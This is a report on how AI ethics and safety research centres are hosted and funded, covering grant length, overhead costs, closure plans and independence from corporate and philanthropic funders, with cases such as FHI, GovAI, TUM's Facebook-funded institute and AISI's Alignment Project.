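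The institute has since announced six new assistant professors, two in each centre. They include Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious diseases; Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI; Dorian Peters, who designs technology for health and wellbeing; and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of morality and used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Hammer's title is Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience. An ordinary medical or philosophy department would be unlikely to advertise that post, but future employers will recognise the rank. At FHI most people had two- or three-year contracts and no prospect of an assistant professorship.

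All six were due to teach in the year they were announced. The institute offers master's degrees in AI ethics, global risk and human-inspired AI, and a PhD in human-inspired AI, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. Students make a centre more useful to its university because they pay fees. They also make it harder to close quickly, because somebody has to teach them until they finish.

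Teaching takes time, however. Bostrom did not require his researchers to teach, and he saw this freedom as one of the main things FHI could offer them. A course on AI also needs rewriting every year, and a lecturer busy with that may not be free when a parliamentary committee asks for advice.

The Cambridge model looks better than FHI's on paper, but the institute is only three years old, and its two older centres had already lasted for years without it. Nobody has investigated its internal disputes as Ough did FHI's, so outsiders might not know if Hammer were spending weeks on paperwork for every small grant.

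### GovAI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a programme that Allan Dafoe started at FHI in 2017, and it became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to become an independent non-profit. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Google's AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told him that he couldn't combine it with his Oxford post, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on that post. GovAI had already considered becoming a non-profit, partly because it expected much less administrative work, and most of its members were based at other institutions.

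Sandberg writes that GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Both accounts may be true. GovAI had reason to be polite in its announcement because it still had colleagues at Oxford, while Sandberg was writing as FHI closed.

The move seems to have gone well. GovAI's acting director, Garfinkel, reported that it had raised $3.8 million in 2021 and had more freedom over hiring, fundraising and new programmes. FHI was still under its freeze. GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, but it still needed a host of some kind. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, became its fiscal sponsor, which let GovAI start work before completing its own legal arrangements. A fiscal sponsor can cause problems too, but a small organisation can usually change sponsors more easily than an institute can move to another faculty.

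GovAI also had to make rules that a university would have made for it. Dafoe planned to co-lead it while working for DeepMind, and a reader of the announcement asked how it could then study the regulation of companies like Google. GovAI replied that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or universities, and that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe was president, which GovAI described as an advisory role. Oxford's ban on holding both posts would have avoided much of this problem, though it was inconvenient for Dafoe.

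GovAI's researchers have published in *Science* and *International Organization*, a leading politics journal, so a centre can keep its academic reputation after leaving a university. But GovAI spent its first years at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI gained prestige from the university at first and later gave back more than it had gained, and GovAI presumably benefited from the university's prestige too. A non-profit that starts without a university may find it harder to get professors to respond.

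### The three hosts compared

| | One department | Cross-faculty institute | Independent non-profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring speed | Often slow, and the department may be able to stop it | Probably slow for permanent posts | Fast if the money is there |
| Careers across disciplines | Best for people in the department's own subject | Posts can match the centre's topics | Open to people without academic careers, but no professorships |
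| Academic standing | Comes from the university | Comes from the university | Has to be earned |
| Students | Doctoral students, mostly in one subject | Its own degrees | Fellows and interns, but normally no degrees |
| Legal risk | The university carries it and sets the rules | The university carries it and sets the rules | The organisation and its board carry it |
| Survival | Depends heavily on one department | Teaching and several subjects give it more support | Depends on donors |

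Hiring speed and careers are harder to separate than they appear in the table. FHI's short contracts let it take a chance on unusual young researchers, but the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that academics with families would rarely leave permanent jobs for a short contract. A non-profit can generally dismiss people more easily than Oxford can, so it needs short contracts less and could offer an experienced economist an open-ended job. She would still have to give up her university post, unless the university agreed to share her.

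A department can support students from other disciplines if it has the money. From 2018, FHI paid scholarships to doctoral students in law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. These students took their degrees in their own subjects, so FHI could not require them to attend its seminars. An institute that awards its own degrees can decide what its students learn.

If a researcher is injured at a conference abroad or sues over her dismissal, her employer has to deal with the legal consequences. Oxford has lawyers and insurers for this, and it asks for a risk assessment before a trip abroad. A new non-profit has to pay for its own legal advice and insurance, and its board is responsible if the organisation ignores the law. A centre that wants a university's protection therefore has to follow the university's rules, though it can reasonably ask the university to apply them quickly.

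None of the three has a clear advantage in survival yet. FHI lasted 19 years inside one department, longer than GovAI or the Cambridge institute has existed. Sandberg thinks that wasn't bad for a three-year project, and he warns that organisations can outlive their purpose and keep using resources that others need. Much of FHI's work has continued elsewhere. By 2025 two of its former researchers, Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, were working at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no link to the university. So a funder might care more about whether a centre's people and unspent money can move if the host turns against it than about whether the centre will still exist in 20 years.

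A single department is a sensible host for a small centre whose staff mostly belong to its discipline, such as a few philosophers who work on AI ethics. A centre that needs lawyers, computer scientists and its own students is probably better off in a cross-faculty institute, provided the institute can create posts without having to ask each department for them. For urgent work, such as forecasts in a pandemic or advice on a bill already in committee, a non-profit is the safest choice.

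A funder could also combine a non-profit with a university by funding a few professors who work part-time at both. The professors could supervise doctoral students while the non-profit hired programmers and signed contracts quickly. But Dafoe's case suggests a university may refuse to share its staff, so the funder should get the university's written consent before offering anyone a job.

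## How long should the money last, and who pays the costs a grant leaves out?

Every centre's host must decide how many people it can afford to employ and for how long. That depends on how long the funding lasts and how much of the centre's real cost it covers.

A long grant lets a centre recruit two groups that a new field needs: people who wouldn't leave a secure job for a two-year contract, and doctoral students, who need three to five years to finish. With a short grant, the funder can stop paying for work that is going badly or that advances in AI have made outdated. Before ChatGPT came out, for instance, the teams that won NSF's 2023 awards had already planned up to five years of work.

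### One year, ten years or fourteen

In the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2015 competition, a project could last three years, but FLI paid for it through a series of one-year grants. Each year a committee would read the team's progress report and decide whether to end, cut, maintain or increase the grant. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said the committee would probably do some of each, because FLI wanted to move money every year to where it would achieve most. Open Philanthropy attributes the instalments to FLI's own funding, which was structured the same way.

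Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' feedback, and from Daniel Dewey's experience of helping to run the grants, that real multi-year grants would have been better. They would have made it easier for researchers to plan and hire, and for universities to approve those plans. Open Philanthropy called this a minor lesson, but most of the grants were small, and relying on annual renewals would have harmed a centre more. If each renewal had, for illustration, a 90% chance of success, a project would have an 81% chance of reaching its third year, which many young researchers would accept. A centre would need nine renewals to last ten years, and its chance of getting them all would be only 39%.

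FLI also required academic finalists to find a host in their department whose post would outlast the grant, so its short grants relied on universities to employ the host for longer.

Leverhulme centres get up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, according to C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice from a Cambridge data science centre. Anna Vignoles, the trust's director, argues in Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) that a charity can wait decades for results, while public funders are under pressure to show them sooner. Elsewhere, she gives the example of the trust's early award to Kostya Novoselov, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on graphene. She admits that important research is much easier to spot afterwards, and the award went to one scientist, so the example supports taking risks more than it supports funding centres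 for ten years.

The Medical Research Council (MRC), the part of UKRI that funds health research, provisionally funds its Centres of Research Excellence for 14 years, but the second seven depend on a review at the end of year six. Under UKRI's *Over-riding principles MRC Centres of Research Excellence* (2023), a centre can change individual research activities on its own and has to consult the MRC only about substantive changes to its overall research challenge.

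The 14 years of funding are not guaranteed, because either the MRC or the university can end the arrangement at any time with six months' notice. In June 2025 the MRC added a clause that lets it change the size of a grant when government decisions affect its budget.

| | FLI projects, 2015 | Leverhulme centres | MRC centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest term | 3 years | 10 years | 14 years |
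| Main review | Every year | Partway through | End of year 6 |
| After the full term | No promise of renewal | Normally no second grant | No extension |

The MRC's timing looks best for a centre on AI and law. A review in year six would have come after the tobacco centres' slow start, whereas an annual committee might have closed them during it. But six years is a long time for an AI centre to go without review, so a funder could add a check on hiring in the second year.

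### The Leverhulme AI centre after ten years

If Leverhulme's ten-year grant to the Cambridge centre began when the centre launched in October 2016, the grant ended in autumn 2026 and the centre has continued since.

In December 2024, University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) advertised a permanent post at the centre, along with a second in AI and ethical design. Both posts last until retirement age if the holder passes a five-year probation. University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design* gives two reasons for the design post: student demand for teaching and supervision, and the centre's plan to expand its courses. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, the centre's parent, has since announced that both professors have arrived. They teach on the centre's two master's programmes.

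The two posts replace only a small part of the grant. At the top of the advertised scale, the salaries come to about £117,000 a year before pension and tax contributions, while Leverhulme paid £1 million a year. Any postdocs whose posts depended on the grant now need other funding, which the new professors are supposed to help raise.

Other evidence suggests the centre is still active. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Dr Rachel Adams*, it has a new executive director and research professor, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* presents the centre to possible donors and lists spokes at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer at Oxford.

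It is harder to find out how much income the centre has replaced. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a June advertisement, puts the parent institute's spending at about £6 million a year but does not divide it among the three centres. Leverhulme's £1 million would be about a sixth of that. The institute could probably survive losing it, but the centre might have to do much less research.

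If other universities behave like Cambridge, they will keep the posts that students' fees help to pay for. This favours researchers who can teach AI ethics to a master's class over those who mainly advise diplomats on autonomous weapons, even if the advisory work was the better reason for the original grant.

### Why winning a grant can cost a university money

Vignoles acknowledges in *Research funding requires research capacity* that the Leverhulme Trust doesn't cover overheads, so every grant needs a contribution from the university. The contribution can be large. The trust is funding five new centres, on any topic, with up to £10 million each, and expects each centre to support around 40 to 50 academics. If they all worked there at once for ten years, a £10 million grant would provide £20,000 to £25,000 a year for each academic, about half the lowest salary on Cambridge's assistant professor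 scale.

The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) explained the problem to staff in August. It drew on earlier calls because the trust had not yet published its rules for the new centres. The main gap is academics' time. The trust will pay for someone to take over up to a third of a centre leader's full-time job for three years, but it pays nothing for the time of co-investigators who don't lead part of the centre. A director who spends half her time on the centre for ten years does the equivalent of five years of full-time work, of which the trust would cover about one year and the university the other four.

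Successful bidders have usually offered more than time. Glasgow suggests that the university fund one studentship per £1 million of grant, or ten for a full-sized centre. It also suggests waiving fees for some international students and letting the centre use facilities cheaply or for free. The departments behind a bid have to approve a budget that loses at least 10%. If that means 10% of the grant, the loss on a £10 million grant would be at least £1 million. Partner universities should expect to contribute at similar levels, so they can lose money too.

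This gives richer departments an advantage unrelated to their ideas. A small philosophy department may have the best proposal on AI and still be unable to afford the costs the grant leaves out. One anonymous reader replied to Vignoles that universities increasingly forbid applications to schemes that don't pay the full cost, including the trust's own early-career fellowships.

Other British funders also pay less than the full cost of the research they support. According to King's College London's *University costing data must be better used to tackle financial crisis*, charities cover 56% of that cost, research councils cover 68%, though their funding model is meant to cover 80%, and industry and government departments cover about three-quarters. The latest annual figures come from the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026). Universities recovered 66.6% of their research costs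 that year, slightly more than the year before, but the shortfall still grew to almost £5.49 billion, as Times Higher Education's *Universities' research costs shortfall rises again* reports.

Universities use international students' fees to cover part of the costs that grants leave out, and Vignoles warns that this income is under immense pressure. A bad year for recruiting international students to business degrees could therefore leave a university unable to host a centre on AI.

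### The American fight over 15%

American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, and that rate applies to nearly all their federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) cites a study of 354 institutions whose negotiated rates averaged 58%. In practice they received about 42%, because the rate does not apply to some direct costs, such as equipment, tuition and most of the money in large subawards.

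On 7 February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, announced a flat 15% rate for indirect costs. The rate would have applied to new and existing university grants from 10 February. If direct costs stayed the same, most universities would have lost 15% to 20% of their yearly NIH funding. NIH pointed out that many private foundations pay 15% or less.

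University associations answered that foundations and federal agencies classify direct and indirect costs differently. A foundation might let a team count an administrator as a direct cost where a federal agency would count her as overhead. Non-profits also fund far less research than the federal government does, with 8.4% of American basic research in 2022 compared with 39.6%. A university can more easily accept 15% for overhead from FLI while a much larger funder pays 42%. If the larger funder also paid 15%, the university would have to find the money elsewhere or turn down more grants.

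A federal court blocked the NIH policy in April 2025, and an appeals court agreed in January 2026. According to the law firm Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), the policy broke the government's own regulations and a ban that Congress had put in every health budget since 2018. Congress first passed that ban after the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap.

The administration did not take the NIH case to the Supreme Court. It also dropped its appeals in related cases over the energy and defence departments and NSF, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations. The NSF case matters to centres such as TRAILS, which NSF funds. But the administration asked for the 15% cap again in its 2027 budget request. Congress's protection for 2026 ran only until 30 September,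 as R&D World notes, so universities depend on Congress to keep renewing it.

Critics of the old system have a point, because universities that can pass on their costs have less reason to cut them. University and research associations have proposed an alternative, the FAIR model, which would base each grant's overhead on what that grant costs the host. This might suit centres on AI and society, because a group of lawyers and philosophers needs offices and payroll services but no animal facility or clean room. With a single rate for the whole university, the group's funder may pay for more than the group uses.

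### Three illustrative calculations

The sums below are illustrative and do not describe any actual grant.

Suppose a $300,000 grant includes overhead at 15% of direct costs. The direct costs are then $300,000 / 1.15, or about $261,000, which leaves about $39,000 for overhead. At a rate of 60%, the same direct costs would need about $157,000 in overhead, so the host is short by nearly $118,000. If the host insisted on 60% and the funder refused to increase the total, only $187,500 would remain for the research. The wording of a cap also matters, because 15% of the whole grant would be $45,000. FLI's call gave the limit only as "at most 15%", and Open Philanthropy's advisers found that some applicants were confused about the rules.

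**Ten years at £1 million a year.** If the funder pays at the start of each year and prices rise by 3% a year, the payments are worth, in millions of pounds of first-year money,

1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + … + 1/1.03⁹ ≈ 8.8

The last payment is worth about £766,000. A centre that could afford ten postdocs at the start could afford fewer than eight by then, if their cost rose with prices. To prevent this, the funder would have to raise the payment every year, to £1.3 million in the tenth year, and spend about £11.5 million in total.

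Funding a centre at £1 million a year from an endowment that pays out 4% takes £25 million. For the payout to keep up with 3% inflation, the investments have to earn about 7% a year after fees. The same £25 million would fund two centres at that rate for ten years, with £5 million left over. Endowing a whole centre is a lot to spend on a subject that may look different in 2040. Endowing one post is cheaper, since a professor who costs £100,000 a year needs £2.5 million, and she can change her research as AI changes.

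### How to stop paying

In a taper, the funder reduces its payments in steps while the centre looks for other income. It could spread the same £2.5 million over four years, paying £1 million, £750,000, £500,000 and £250,000, instead of paying £1 million a year for two and a half years. The extra time helps only if someone else is willing to pay. A centre the size of CSET could not cover its costs with a series of grants like the $275,000 it got from the Hewlett Foundation. A taper also forces the director to decide every year which staff to let go, and those with the best offers elsewhere may leave before the decision is made.

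Permanent posts give more security, but the funder has to ask for them before it signs, while the university still wants the grant. It should ask for a specific number of posts by a specific date, such as two by the eighth year, because a vague promise to support the centre is worth little. The MRC expects its hosts to help support key staff positions and to give the centre first use of the space and facilities named in its application. A university that already loses money on research may refuse to go further, or may agree and then choose posts that bring in students.

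Staged renewal works if centres learn the decision early enough. An MRC centre that fails its year-six review gets up to two years to close, but must finish within a year of the end of its first seven years. That gives staff time to find jobs and some students time to finish. TRAILS could learn only about a month before its money ends whether NSF will renew it. If the MRC instead ends funding by giving notice, it pays for six months and honours outstanding contracts, but not staff costs, so the university has to pay for any redundancies. A host should read the notice clause before it offers anyone a long contract.

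A planned closure is the simplest ending, and it suits a centre whose subject will probably become outdated, such as one that tests how people use the current generation of AI agents. Because everyone knows the closing date from the start, the director can stop admitting four-year doctoral students four years before closure, or get the university to guarantee their supervision, and can reserve money to publish data and finish papers. FHI's staff had no such plan when the faculty decided not to renew their contracts.

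A funder can also combine these endings. With £10 million it could pay a centre £1 million a year for eight years, then £800,000, £600,000, £400,000 and £200,000, on condition that the university creates two permanent posts before the first cut. The cash total matches a ten-year Leverhulme grant, though inflation would reduce the value of the later payments more. The centre would last two years longer, and its staff would know the dates of the cuts eight years ahead.

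## Can a centre stay independent of those who pay for it?

Money can influence research in four ways. A funder can choose the topic, choose the people, or control what they publish. The centre can also censor itself without being threatened, because a director who hopes for a second grant has a reason not to annoy whoever gave the first.

The tobacco industry provides some of the clearest examples of funders' influence, because lawsuits made its internal papers public. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the industry's history with technology companies' funding of universities today. Tobacco firms set up a council to pay for research on smoking and health, but most of the money went to other subjects. The people in charge of the funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive and looked for studies that might blame lung cancer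 on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At the University of Toronto, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from a law conference after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. This might have made organisers of the next conference more cautious about its programme.

Funders of AI research have used the other two routes openly. Open Philanthropy built its Berkeley centre around Stuart Russell, and one of its advisers sat on the panel for FLI's 2015 grants. Some government-sponsored research posts in Manchester require the sponsor's approval before publication. None of this is improper in itself. A cancer charity, for example, can reasonably decline to pay for astronomy. But a funder's choice of topic becomes a problem when it also rules out answers the funder would dislike.

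### Facebook in Munich, Google in Cambridge

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Quiñonero Candela (2019) wrote in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* that the centre would be independent. TUM said the support came "without further specifications".

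In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), the institute's head, Christoph Lütge, said he had written confirmation that it could spend the money on any research it liked. No Facebook employees would sit on the advisory board, and he was looking for other backers. He planned to hire doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent professorships. He argued that with fewer salaries to protect, the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant, and therefore under less pressure to avoid antagonising Facebook.

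That may be true of the institute, but it is less convincing for its postdocs. A researcher whose contract ends in two years needs another job, and Facebook employs many AI researchers. A permanent professor could criticise the company with much less risk.

The contract also required the university to get Facebook's written approval before replacing the director. Facebook may never have used this clause, but it is a strange condition for a gift to an independent institute.

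Outsiders had trouble checking the contract's terms. In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government what they were. The science ministry replied that any influence by Facebook was ruled out, but that it did not have the exact text, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It was relying on what the university had told it. The federal government took the view in Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* that company money does not call the independence of research into question.

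Some critics worried less about the research than about the publicity. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which a company tries to hold off regulation by claiming to behave ethically, though she said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Lütge saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. But even a completely independent centre can be useful to its funder simply by existing. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the tobacco council had supported, and good research at those universities would have made the list more impressive.

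Google's October 2023 agreement with Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) provides an unrestricted grant, so the centre can, at least formally, choose its own projects. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research* lists the work the grant helps to pay for, including responsible AI, robotics, healthcare and climate change, as well as PhD places for students from under-represented groups. None of these areas seems especially likely to produce findings unfavourable to Google, though "responsible AI" is broad enough to include research that could.

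Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reported that Google was the centre's first funding partner and that Zoubin Ghahramani had played a leading part in the collaboration. Ghahramani was both a vice-president of Google DeepMind and a Cambridge professor. Someone who holds both posts can quickly learn what each side needs, but also has a stake in both. Oxford refused to let Allan Dafoe hold two such posts, which protected it from this conflict but contributed to its loss of GovAI.

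CHIA still invites companies and donors to support it. More funders would help protect its independence, since a centre with one main funder can hardly risk losing it. The centre's work with Quechua speakers, who are shaping language technology on their own terms, shows that its interests extend well beyond Google's products. A study with findings unwelcome to Google would be a harder test of its independence.

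### Companies in the Alignment Project

Four AI companies have funded AISI's Alignment Project. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the backers when it started, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. AISI gives no separate figures for the other three, so outsiders can't tell whether companies supply a quarter of the fund or more than half.

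Experts review the proposals, so a company can't simply direct money to a professor it favours. The companies also have less need to influence the topic, because they too want better alignment methods. But a researcher who thinks the companies should stop building more powerful models would find little in the programme to apply for.

AISI also tests these companies' models. The donations fund outside researchers, not the testers' salaries, which reduces the conflict of interest. But officials may still find it awkward to ask a company for another £5 million just after publishing a damning report on its model.

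### How common are ties to companies?

Abdalla and Abdalla listed the research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, and separately for any tie to those companies, including a past job, an internship or a funded PhD. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if she had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

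| | All computer science | AI | AI ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professors | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Direct funding unknown | 118 | 52 | 16 |
| Had direct company funding, where known | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Same, if none of the unknowns had it | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Same, if all of the unknowns had it | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Had any company tie, where known | 84% | 88% | 97% |

Because of missing data, anywhere from 39% to 71% of the ethics group could have received direct funding. Professors who work on AI ethics were no more likely to have received company grants than AI professors in general, so this is not evidence that companies singled them out. The "any tie" category is very broad, since it counts an internship ten years ago as much as a large grant last year. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that four elite departments may not represent other departments.

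They also looked at the journals *Nature* and *Science* and found 17 opinion pieces by researchers on AI's effects on society. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies.

Financial ties don't show that findings are biased. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, and they say they are not questioning anyone's integrity. They argue that people who spend years around a company's money and ideas may absorb its view of the problem, for instance that unfair algorithms need a technical fix. This is plausible, but their figures can't test it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language technology, but it also declines to call such conflicts a problem in themselves.

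*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. They may be cited more simply because companies chose better researchers or gave them more computing power. But if the most-cited papers mostly build on other company-funded work, companies can influence what young researchers think is worth studying, even when every result is correct.

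### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better measurements. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by the research network Cochrane, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

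One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. But that doesn't explain why the review found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the studies' own results (risk ratio 0.83), although only six papers had looked at this. Weak methods, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the bias either. Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had examined how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit, but their data were too different to combine.

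This is the best-measured evidence that sponsorship is associated with conclusions, but it may not apply to AI centres. A drug company usually sells the product being tested, so analysts can count how often trials favour the sponsor's product. A philosopher's paper on whether judges should use risk scores has no comparable result. Trials of similar drugs also resemble one another, and most reports declare who paid, which makes them fairly easy to compare. Even within medicine, less is known about sponsorship in basic research than in trials, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

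The closest parallel in AI is probably a company that pays outsiders to assess its own model. Nobody seems to have measured the bias at centres on law or ethics. It could be smaller because no sale depends on the paper, or larger because essay writers have more freedom than researchers following a trial protocol.

### Cremer and Kemp on large donors

Philanthropic funders, like companies, have opinions about the work they fund. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, partly for depending on a few very rich people. Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. Donors often had advisory roles too. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Elon Musk sat on its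 advisory board.

Cremer and Kemp thought the field's leading ideas were close to those of its donors and far from those of most people. Under Nick Bostrom's original definition, a permanent failure to reach advanced technology is an existential catastrophe. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp argued that such values affect policy advice. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord treats AI as the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping it.

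Their case that donors caused this is mostly circumstantial. People who already held these ideas may have attracted donors who agreed with them, and Bostrom published his main papers before most of the money arrived. Cremer's forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, offers more direct evidence. She reported that senior scholars had privately warned that she and Kemp could lose their funding for criticising central figures in effective altruism, and that some people had tried to stop publication for fear of offending donors. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified.

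Several funders replied under the post. One wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, offered to pay for critiques. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but they don't remove the problem, because the scholars had censored themselves, or tried to censor others, without a funder telling them to.

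Other readers defended a funder's right to choose. One thought the paper was poorly argued and that researchers who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their grants. Another pointed out that an animal rights charity can prefer applicants who care about animals. A third replied that a funder that starts by requiring a shared aim may, over years of judging people's work, end up requiring agreement with its conclusions. I think that describes the danger correctly, and no rule can entirely prevent it, since a funder has to judge quality somehow.

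Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre, so both were criticising donors who had supported their employers. Cremer and Kemp (2024) were able to republish the critique in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, but Cremer wrote that many people had privately thanked the pair for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

Her remedies included breaking up the big funding bodies and giving people lower down more control over grants. Opponents think democratic control would stop funders from taking chances on unpopular causes. The field still depends heavily on one donor.

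### Governments as sponsors

A security agency can influence a centre through all four routes at once. At GCHQ's new centre in Manchester, few applicants would risk proposing to study whether the agency should use AI for surveillance at all. An agency may also require security checks on staff. It has better reasons than a company for keeping results secret, so a refusal to let researchers publish is harder to challenge.

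Other public funders rarely need to approve a paper, but politicians can take the money away. The American cancellations of 2025 ended grants that had already passed expert review. TRAILS kept its award but changed how it describes itself, and an outsider can't tell whether that was self-censorship or an ordinary rewrite.

Public money doesn't always free researchers from the companies they study, because companies can also work through politicians. In the 1990s, according to Abdalla and Abdalla, Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds worked with elected officials to put language in a US spending bill that would bar funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry.

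### Safeguards and what they cost

Publication rights are the simplest protection for a centre's independence. When Facebook promised in 2018 to let independent academics study social media and elections, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that the company would have no prior control over what they published. The right has no direct downside for researchers, but a company can respond by sharing less data, which makes the right less useful. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that most findings about technology's harms remain trade secrets.

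**Disclosure** takes a few hours a year. CSET names its largest donors. Abdalla and Abdalla would not have had 118 unknowns if every professor had posted a full funding history, as they recommend. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on readers to allow for it. It also fails when people leave things out. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), one article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that future rules might affect. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta.

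A centre can more easily risk offending a funder if it has several and caps the share each provides. Denmark's Pioneer Centre, for example, has five funders. A centre with a 25% cap needs at least four, and can lose any one of them without closing. However, it has to write separate reports for each funder, and a new centre may have to turn down most of its first big offer. CHIA could hardly have met such a cap when Google was its first partner.

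The drug evidence suggests that mixed funding protects independence only somewhat. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

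**Selection by outsiders**, as in the Alignment Project, keeps funders from choosing the people they fund. Organising reviewers takes time and money, but the harder part in AI is finding reviewers who are really outsiders. Of the 33 ethics professors whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, only one had no tie to a large technology company. A panel could include more lawyers and social scientists, but it would still need someone who could judge the mathematics.

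Pooled funds go further than having several funders, because the money is combined and a grantee may not know whose she is spending. Humanity AI pools money from ten foundations, each of which gives up some control and some of the credit. Pooling also leaves rejected applicants with fewer other funders to try.

**Refusing company money** protects a centre most completely from company influence, but examples among AI centres are hard to find. The nearest case is Access Now, a human rights organisation that left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by Google, Facebook and other large firms, because it saw no sign that the partnership was changing how those firms behaved. Access Now gave up its membership but no research budget, and a centre might lose much more. Toronto's Vector Institute gets about a third of its money from industry. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project could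 make about 12 fewer grants of £450,000.

As a compromise, Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that AI ethics separate from computer science and refuse company money, while engineers continue to accept it for technical work. Refusing company money makes sense for a centre that studies whether companies should pay for the damage their agents do, but less sense for a mathematician trying to predict how training will turn out, because it is hard to see which answer a sponsor would want. The split would also separate the disciplines that these centres were supposed to bring together.

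None of these measures does much to stop staff who hope for renewal from trying to please the funder. A long, non-renewable grant, like Leverhulme's ten-year one, removes that incentive. By the eighth or ninth year, though, the director will be looking for new funders and may start being careful about what the centre writes about them.
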